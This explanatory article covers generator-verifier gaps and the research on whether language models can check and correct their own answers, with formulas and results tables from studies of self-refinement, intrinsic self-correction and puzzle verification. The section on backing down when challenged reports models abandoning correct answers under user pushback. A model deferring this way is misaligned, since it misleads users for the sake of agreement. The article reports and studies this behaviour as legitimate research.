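# Generator-verifier gaps and the limits of language model self-verification

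## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

A generator-verifier gap is a difference between how well a system produces answers and how well it can tell good answers from bad ones. The term is used mostly in work on large language models. The generator is the model that writes a candidate answer. The verifier is whatever judges that answer, which can be the same model under a different prompt, another model, a program, or a person. In self-verification, one model fills both roles.

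Interest in the gap comes from the popular generate-and-check loop. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a simple version. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier outputs "accept" or "reject" with a comment. After a rejection, the generator uses the comment to try again. The loop ends at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of rounds. Other designs sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model on answers it has approved.

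People who build loops of generation and verification expect the whole loop to be more competent than the model alone. An outside checker, such as a proof checker, a reference test suite, a known answer, or a human, can supply the extra competence. If the model verifies its own output, no outside information enters the loop, so any improvement has to come from the model being better at judging than at writing. Jain points out in *The Self-Verification Cliff* that every training loop without an external checker assumes the model has this advantage.

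### The intuition from computational complexity

Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but checking the completed grid takes a minute, because you only need to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this contrast precise. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is in NP, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, then for some problems an algorithm can check a solution in polynomial time but no algorithm can find one in polynomial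 time.

Citing NP as evidence that checking is easy is circular, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the counterexample of programs that eventually halt. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Commenters replied that whoever commissions the program can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or demand a proof that it does. That is a good reply for ordinary delegation, but it is weaker when the producer is searching for cases that fool the checker, as a generator trained to win a verifier's approval is under pressure to do.

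The gap between checking and producing varies just as much across everyday tasks. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists sudoku and crosswords as quick to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one.

### Why a language model may not inherit the asymmetry

Complexity theory counts the steps of the best algorithm. A language model follows that algorithm only if it has learned to in training, so its skill at checking depends on its training data as well as on how hard the task is. Checking a 4×4 sudoku means inspecting four rows, four columns and four boxes. Yet Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found that only the largest models they tested could improve their sudoku answers by checking them, while much smaller models could improve their answers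 to school arithmetic this way. Their explanation, which they admit is after the fact, is that training text contains plenty of checked mathematics and little checked sudoku. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, go further and argue that complexity should be irrelevant to the extent that a model relies on approximate retrieval.

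*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a counterargument, which treats reasoning as a long chain of deductions from premises to conclusion. The generator has to find a whole chain that holds together, whereas the verifier only has to confirm that each step is valid. This is plausible, but it assumes that the verifier is reliable on single steps. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps and its errors are independent, it will reject about 45% of correct thirty-step arguments.

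A gap can also open for facts, even though there is nothing to compute. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual gaps from computational ones (sudoku, proofs) and aesthetic ones (recognizing good prose without being able to write it). The researchers invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a nonexistent disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrased statements of them. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could recall a fact and whether it could judge if a given version was true. For a while the models could recognize facts well above chance but recall almost none, and this gap usually closed as they trained on more statements of each fact. When the researchers then rewrote the training sentences with new answers, the models produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well, so verification lagged behind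 generation.

### The gap as a number

It is tempting to measure the gap by subtracting a model's accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging. The two numbers aren't comparable, since a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time by luck. Song and colleagues measure what the verdicts are worth to the generator instead:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

The generator f assigns a probability to every possible answer to each question. J(f) is its average correctness, which is the probability that an answer drawn from f to a randomly drawn question is right. The verifier g gives each answer a score, which is used in place of its true correctness. A weighting rule turns these scores into weights of zero or more. Reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by its weight, then rescales the probabilities for each question so that they add up to one. The simplest rule filters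 the answers by giving weight 1 to those whose scores reach a threshold and 0 to the rest. When f and g are the same model, the gap is called the self-gap.

The gap is positive if, on every question, right answers tend to get higher weights than wrong ones. It can also be negative, and it is zero if the scores carry no information. It is also zero if the generator always gives the same answer, because there is nothing to choose between. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement.

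Filtering is easy to work through by hand. Suppose a share p of the generator's answers is right, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate s. Then the accuracy among accepted answers is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)s)

If p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and s = 0.3, a verifier shown 100 answers accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 36 of the 54 accepted answers are right, or 67%. If t = s, the formula reduces to p and filtering gains nothing, whatever value t and s share. For example, a verifier that accepts every answer from a generator with 90% accuracy is useless as a filter, even though its verdicts are correct 90% of the time.

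False acceptances matter more than false rejections in the example. Eliminating false rejections (t = 1) raises the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 67% to 69%, while cutting false acceptances from 30% to 10% raises it to 86%. The original verifier helps much less on hard material. At p = 0.05, only 14% of the answers it accepts are correct.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation as a forecast. Its "verifier gain", the accuracy among accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, estimates the improvement from sampling until the verifier accepts. Across 144 pairs of models, the forecast matched the real gains better with ten attempts than with three. However, the estimate can mislead when questions are pooled. If a model always gets one question right and another wrong, a verifier that accepts only answers to the first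 will accept only correct answers, but resampling cannot improve the model's accuracy on either question. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it reweights answers within each question.

### Coverage and the selection shortfall

A selection method can only pick a correct answer if the generator has produced one. Its accuracy is therefore capped by coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Self-consistency, also called majority voting, is a selection method that needs no verifier. It samples several answers and keeps the most common one. This works when correct samples agree and wrong ones differ from each other, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested majority voting on a number puzzle called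 Countdown and reports that it picked a wrong answer 24.7% of the time on problems with both right and wrong answers among the samples. A trained verifier reduced that to 3.1%.

The selection shortfall is coverage minus the accuracy of the chosen answer. Some papers call this the generation-verification gap too. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as pass@k minus the selection method's success rate, so shrinking the gap is an improvement, whereas a shrinking gap in Song and colleagues' sense means that the verifier is adding less.

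Suppose a single sample is right 40% of the time and coverage is 80%. If a verifier's choice is right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points and the shortfall is 25. If a better verifier's choice is right 70% of the time, the gap is 30 points and the shortfall is 10. The gap grows as the shortfall shrinks because they add up to the headroom, coverage minus single-sample accuracy, which is 40 points in both cases. Drawing more samples raises the headroom, so the gap and the shortfall can then both grow.

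Jain reports results for GPT-5.4-mini on 86 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. With eight samples per problem, at least one was right for 54.7% of the problems, and the one the model chose was right for 41.9%, a shortfall of 12.8 points. Jain puts the share of headroom recovered at 36%, which works out to a gain of about 7 points. The same experiment could accurately be cited as evidence that self-verification helps or that it falls short.

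### Revising instead of filtering

In intrinsic self-correction a model revises its own answer with no feedback except what it generates itself. The arithmetic differs from filtering, because a second pass can damage answers that were already right. With initial accuracy p, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the outcome as

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × repair rate − p × spoiling rate

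where the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. At p = 0.9, spoiling 5% of right answers costs 4.5 points. Only a tenth of the answers are wrong, so the model must repair 45% of them to break even. At p = 0.4 the same spoiling rate needs a repair rate of just over 3%.

Two of Zhang's cases show how much the starting point matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, began at 17% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Revision repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, and accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet it lost 1.1 points. By either rate the larger model was at least as good a reviser. It simply had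 far more right answers to lose. (The tasks differ too, so this is an illustration of the formula and not a comparison of the models.)

Repeating the revision doesn't avoid this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyzes a single question over many rounds, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer and that the two rates stay fixed. The chance of being right then converges to the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and spoiling rates, regardless of where it started. With a 20% repair rate and a 5% spoiling rate, the limit is 80%, so the chance rises toward 80% for a question that starts at 40% and falls toward it for one that starts at 90%.

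False rejections therefore matter more in a revision loop than in filtering, because the loop sends a rejected correct answer back to be rewritten, whereas a filter can usually accept a later correct answer.

### Three jobs under one name

"Self-verification" can mean deciding whether an answer is acceptable, finding where it goes wrong, or producing a better one. A model can be adequate at one of these and poor at the others. Wu and Raghunathan note that training on final-answer labels can teach a verifier to recognize that a solution is wrong without teaching it to find the flaw, such as a missed boundary case or a lemma applied where its conditions fail.

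They also found that locating the error has some value even when the verdict is always correct. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, mathematics problems that it normally solved less than a fifth of the time, and replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones. In the baseline, the model was told only that a rejected solution appeared to be incorrect. Adding the untrained model's own comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points, and comments from a verifier trained to diagnose errors added another 3.2.

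Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't establish that revising it will help. Zhang observes that an answer the model is unsure of may stay wrong after revision, while a correct answer it is confident in may easily change to a wrong one.

### Where outside information gets in

In the last experiment the true verdicts came from an answer key, so the loop was not closed even though the model wrote every comment. Many results reported as self-improvement have an opening of this kind somewhere. These are the usual places to look:

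- The stopping rule. If a program halts the revision as soon as the answer matches a key, each further round tells the model that its last answer was wrong. Stechly and colleagues note that this alone solves a multiple-choice question with n options after at most n − 1 rejections, provided the model doesn't repeat itself. A sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong answer, is a powerful stopping rule even if it gives no explanation.
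- Tests. Someone who writes test cases or an answer key in advance has done part of the checking before the model starts, which Wei calls front-loading. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs by repeated guess-and-check, depends on external evaluators to guide its search, and *V1* (2026) proposes a model's own pairwise comparisons as the guiding signal in searches of this kind. Tests that the model writes itself are a mixed case: running them gives real information about what the code does, but none about whether the tests ask for the right thing.
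- Tools. A calculator, a search engine or a proof checker such as Lean returns results that the model did not make up, even if the model chose what to ask.
- Training labels. These are easy to miss because they leave no trace when the system runs. Small amounts can matter: Saad-Falcon and colleagues use correct labels for 1% of their test questions to estimate how hard a task is, and Song and colleagues report results at the best-performing score thresholds, which take known answers to find. Wu and Raghunathan show a verifier the reference solution during training, then teach a second copy to imitate its comments without seeing the solution. They also tested a version in which the model learned from its own feedback and never saw a reference solution, but the reward in that training still came from comparing its final answers with the known ones.

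## Models reviewing their own answers with no outside help

In March 2023, three research groups reported large gains from methods in which a language model criticizes its own answer and then tries again. In October, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois reported that this kind of review made answers to reasoning problems worse. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier methods that succeeded on reasoning problems used an answer key.

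### Answer, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, write feedback on it, and revise the draft using that feedback. They repeated this up to four times, keeping all the earlier drafts and comments in the prompt. They did no training, but their prompts included examples of good feedback, which named the phrase to change and proposed a change. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. The exception was school mathematics, where no model gained more than 0.2 points and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems.

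Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, developed a similar loop, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), for agents that click and type on web pages. They also tried it on reasoning questions. After answering, the model receives the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then another prompt to improve the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.4% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and also rose on seven other benchmarks.

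The third method, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), adds a memory. An actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When the model retried without the notes, it solved none of the questions it had failed the first time.

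### Taking the answer key away

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that RCI and Reflexion both used the correct answers to decide when to stop. In RCI, Kim and colleagues ended the loop as soon as the output matched the known answer. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues graded each HotpotQA attempt against the known answer and retried only the failures. A loop like this can't lower accuracy, because it never revises a correct answer. Kim and colleagues disclosed that they used the known answers, and their appendix reports that without them, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.8% on GSM8K and from 64.6% to 46.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

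In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues gave the models no answer key, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. They used GSM8K (1,319 problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 questions) and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiment, with no articles to consult. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B on 200 random questions from each of the two larger sets. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came mostly from earlier papers. For the other two models, the researchers wrote a more neutral prompt, which begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect".

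| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
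| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Every score rose when the models had the answer key, but none finished higher than it started without it. Random guessing could produce much of the gain with the key. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a model told that its first choice is wrong has a 50% chance of finding the right answer with two different guesses among the other four. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, and random guessing would have raised it to 87.9%.

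The evidence that review doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. In a sample of 200 questions, each question is worth half a percentage point. After review, GPT-4-Turbo answered three fewer questions correctly on GSM8K and two fewer on CommonSenseQA. With a different review prompt, it answered one fewer correctly on each, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 answered 13 fewer correctly on GSM8K. Only Llama-2, and GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, had very large losses.

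In one of the failures, GPT-3.5 is asked how much a man spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answers $75. When the next prompt tells it to find problems with its answer, it claims to find one, halves the number of days, and changes the answer to $37.50. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it switched, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It switched more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong options there are all somewhat relevant to the question, so a prompt that hints at a mistake can easily push the model to a different option.

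The paper also offers a more general explanation. If a model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first response should already be the best one available, and a review prompt can only pull the model away from it. I think this explanation is too broad, because the same paper shows that GPT-3.5 can do far better than its first response with no outside help, by taking a majority vote over several attempts. The paper's narrower diagnosis, that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct, fits the data better.

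### Why accurate models lose easily

The revision formula from the previous section shows how good that judgment has to be. A revision breaks even when

repair rate / spoiling rate = p / (1 − p)

where p is the initial accuracy. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, at 62%, the repair rate has to be 1.6 times the spoiling rate. For GPT-3.5, at 76%, it has to be about three times as high, and for GPT-4, at 95.5%, it has to be 21 times as high. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, so a perfect reviser could have gained nine questions. It ended with 178 right, which means that it spoiled at least 13 of the 191, or 7%.

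Models that start with low accuracy can also get worse when they review their own answers. Llama-2 had many wrong answers to fix, but its accuracy still fell the most because it changed at least 41% of its right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones.

### Unequal samples and weak first prompts

Huang and colleagues found two more problems in the earlier work. One concerns multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, and answer again. Debate beats a single answer, but it uses many more responses. The researchers re-ran a published version on all of GSM8K, with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, and compared it with self-consistency (majority voting) at the same number of responses.

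| Responses | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no debate yet | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. The original debate paper compared debate with a vote over three responses, and by that comparison debate wins narrowly. When both methods use nine responses, debate scores five points lower than voting, and the second round of debate did not improve on the first. Huang and colleagues conclude that the copies of the model were mostly reaching a consensus, and that counting votes is a better way to do that.

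The other problem is a weak first prompt. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, CommonGen-Hard, the model has to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, and the score is the share of those words it includes. The original first prompt didn't clearly say that all the words had to appear, though the feedback prompt implied it by asking which ones were missing. In the original experiment, self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that includes all of the words, and the first drafts scored 81.8%. Self-correcting these drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

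Outside information can also enter a loop through a prompt. Here, a person wrote the second prompt and included part of the task in it, although no one supplied an answer key.

### Finding errors and repairing them

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

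Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time, even with a separate prompt for each step. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, reached 24.7% at best. The more outputs a model had to produce per solution to check it carefully, the more often it reported errors in solutions that had none.

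To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once it was located, the researchers told the model which step was wrong. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce a different one, and then continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected 5% to 22% of them.

Knowing the location of an error helps a lot, but "can correct them" in the title overstates the result, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Madaan and colleagues also found problems with locating and fixing errors when they read 35 failures of Self-Refine in mathematics and code optimization. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The model failed to carry out good feedback in only 6%.

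Even perfect information about where the error is doesn't remove the problem with high accuracy. On the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that their method would raise a model from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower one that started at 99% to 92.8%. The loss arises because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer, and rewriting the step can then break it. (The estimate is rough. It extrapolates from 45 right answers, of which the method spoiled three.)

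In simulations, using an imperfect error-finder repaired more answers than it spoiled on most of the tasks once the locations it gave were correct 60–70% of the time. Most of the original answers were wrong, so a more accurate model would need a better error-finder. In the same study, a small model trained to find errors beat PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 38%.

### Backing down when challenged

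A model that can't tell whether its answer is right has little reason to keep it when challenged. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models back down in its FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model either confirms it or changes it. The challenge is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

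The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording. Accuracy fell by 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The drop also varied widely by model, from 1 point for Cohere's Command-XL, whose accuracy was already low on several of the tasks, to 35 points for Claude 1.3.

Every model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which suggests some judgment, but not enough to improve accuracy. GPT-4 started at 88.4% and abandoned 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. At that starting accuracy, it had to repair wrong answers at nearly eight times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to break even. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

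*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* explains this kind of decline in terms of the limit that accuracy approaches as a model repeatedly revises its answers. A prompt such as "Are you sure?" makes the model less confident, so it changes more right answers to wrong ones, and the limit can fall below the starting accuracy.

This experiment is a less pure test of self-review than Huang and colleagues' because a user who says "I don't think so" is supplying information, which is false whenever the answer was right. Some of the models' reversals are probably deference to the user rather than failures of judgment. Consistent with this, Laban and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on conversations, half of which called for keeping its original answer, and cut its average accuracy loss from 9.5 points to 3.8.

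### What a second pass can add

The case for self-correction is reasonable outside of reasoning problems. Self-Refine's large gains came mostly on tasks that involve style, preference or a list of requirements. When GPT-4 rewrote its dialogue replies, a GPT-4 judge preferred the new version in 74.6% of comparisons and the old one in 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments had a 71% correlation with human preferences on this task. A model can write a dull or incomplete first draft even when it can recognize a lively or complete one, and it's easier to see that a reply ignores the user's question than that a proof has a subtle gap.

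The content of the feedback also mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and zero with no feedback. To check whether the gains came only from extra attempts, the researchers also had ChatGPT write four independent drafts. Human judges still preferred the refined version to all four.

Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may work for style and safety, and they re-ran only one of the Self-Refine tasks. But their result on that task is reason for caution about the others. Even with the better prompt, the first drafts left out almost a fifth of the required words. A review should catch that kind of omission, but it made the results worse. Any criteria written for a review can also go in the first prompt, so the fair comparison is with a model that had them from the start.

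In moral self-correction, a prompt asks the model to avoid bias or toxicity. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked Mistral-7B questions about people of different ages. The text didn't contain the answers, so the only unbiased reply was that the answer was unknown. Instructions not to rely on stereotypes raised the share of unbiased replies from 59% to 87%. The model also made its own text less toxic when asked, but these revisions succeeded more often than it correctly picked the less toxic of two of its own responses. It seems a model can follow a criterion when revising without being able to judge reliably whether it has met it.

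### The same test on newer models

The reasoning results above all come from 2023 models, which are far weaker than current ones. In 2026, two groups repeated the prompt-only test on newer models and got more mixed results.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Most scores rose after the models reviewed their own answers. The biggest gains were on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses, where checking a proposed solution is mechanical. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Almost no right answers became wrong. The researchers also had two other models rate how easy 23 kinds of reasoning problem are to verify, and those rated easier to verify tended to gain more from review (a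 rank correlation of 0.65). Movie recommendations, which were rated low for ease of verification, got worse.

Their counts for the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, show how the strongest model differed from a weaker one:

| Model | First answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38% | 24% | 25% | +5 points |
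| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | +1 point |

Flash Lite changed a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones but still ended with more right answers than it started with, because it had so many wrong ones to correct. Gemini 3 Pro made almost none of its right answers wrong, a big improvement on GPT-4 in 2023, but it also corrected few of its mistakes. This fits a finding by Li, cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones do, because strong models' errors are more fundamental.

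Two of Huang and colleagues' objections still apply. First, the revised answers took two or three calls to the model instead of one, but Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote. Second, the first prompts may have been weak. For the open-ended questions, Stav and colleagues first told the model that it was a "precise short-answer engine" and had to give an exact string or number, whereas they later asked it for a critique and then for reasoning. Some of the gain could come from letting the model think in writing.

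The results are worse in Zhang's broader study of 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. At the extremes, one coding model rose from 56% to 84% on Corr2Cause and another fell from 82% to 40%. Zhang also compared five review prompts on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it the least, while those that pushed the model to switch made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, much as in the FlipFlop experiment.

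Weak first answers may also be inflating some of these gains. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on GSM8K started from 17%, whereas the older but larger Llama-2 scored 62% on the same test in 2023. Other results reflect the software around the model. OLMo-3-7B's GSM8K score did not change because the program kept the model's previous answer whenever it could read one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong, but it often reached its token limit before finishing its reasoning.

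Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those are reasoning models, whose training already rewards checking and backtracking before they give a first answer, so they probably have fewer errors left to find when asked to review it.

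## Puzzles and plans with and without a sound verifier

When a model reviews its own answers and they get worse, the fault could lie in its verdicts, its criticism or its revisions. Experimenters can separate these causes with puzzles that a short program can check, because they can keep the same generator and replace the model's verdicts with the program's correct ones. Stechly and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on four tasks, using 100 problems from each.

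### Four tasks that a program can check

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number exactly once. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 offered 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but leaves out a 1. One correct answer is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. The checking program confirms that the expression uses the right numbers and then evaluates it.

Graph coloring is the task of coloring a set of points, some of them joined by edges, so that no edge connects two points of the same color. The researchers generated small random graphs and allowed GPT-4 the smallest number of colors that works for each one. Their program checks a coloring by comparing the colors at the two ends of each edge.

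In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. A program called VAL carries out the plan step by step, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the final arrangement meets the goal. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules under misleading names, such as an action called "succumb" that requires a condition called "pain". The renaming does not affect a planning program.

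In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. The loop ended if the verdict was favorable. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, with all its earlier answers and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions the program checked the answers, and its feedback to GPT-4 was either just that the answer was wrong or also what the first error was. The simplest version had no feedback. GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, and the program picked out a correct answer if one appeared.

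| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, yes or no | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| 15 fresh tries, sound verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh tries, sound verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
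| Majority vote over 15 tries | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique clearly hurt performance only on graph coloring. The losses of two problems on Game of 24 and four on Mystery Blocksworld could be chance, and performance on Blocksworld improved by 15 points.

### What a sound yes or no is worth

When a sound verifier checks fresh tries, accuracy equals coverage, because the verifier never misses a right answer. GPT-4 wrote at least one correct expression for 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles in 15 tries. A majority vote found the right answer for only 6%, a selection shortfall of 22 points, because right answers were too rare to win.

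Guessing with a sound verifier can nearly match more elaborate methods. Tree of Thoughts, a search system in which GPT-4 proposes and rates partial solutions, had a reported accuracy of 74% on 100 Game of 24 puzzles. Stechly and colleagues reached 70% on the same puzzles with 150 plain guesses per puzzle, a number they chose to match the cost of Tree of Thoughts.

They conclude that the content of criticism matters little as long as the verdict is sound. This holds for three of the four tasks, where naming the first error changed accuracy by no more than two points. Listing every error didn't help either. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first failed action raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh tries. This is probably because the steps before the first illegal action are often worth keeping, whereas one conflict in a graph gives little guidance on how to recolor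 the rest.

GPT-4 could not provide this useful kind of criticism itself. In a separate test, it judged 40 of its own Blocksworld plans that contained an illegal action. It called 25 of them invalid, but it never correctly named both the first illegal action and the condition that action violated.

### How an informative verifier can still lose

The researchers also measured GPT-4's verdicts outside the loop by having it judge a mixture of correct answers, answers with one mistake, random answers, and answers it had generated itself. The fourth column below shows the result of the filtering formula from the first section, with p set to the accuracy of GPT-4's single answers.

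| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that would be right | One answer | Self-critique loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 29% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph coloring | 4% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 75% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% | 19% | 4% | 0% |

Overall accuracy hides how bad the graph-coloring verdicts were. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of 500 colorings correctly, but it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. A verifier that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. GPT-4 also accepted wrong colorings slightly more often than right ones, so the answers it accepted would be worse than unfiltered ones. (It accepted only five correct colorings in all, so the difference may be chance, in which case the verdicts carried no information.)

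Useless verdicts alone would not have reduced accuracy from 16% to 2%. The rates in the table imply a final score of about 13% if every attempt had been as good as the first. According to Stechly and colleagues, the loop rejected most answers and then ran out of rounds on later, worse ones. GPT-4's criticisms may have made the later answers worse. In at least half of its 500 checks, it cited an edge that was not in the graph, usually between two points of the same color. In one example, a coloring had three real conflicts, and GPT-4 reported only one of them and invented another. A model that tries to satisfy such criticism has to solve a harder puzzle than the original. Because it is allowed only the minimum number of colors, a few invented edges can make the puzzle impossible.

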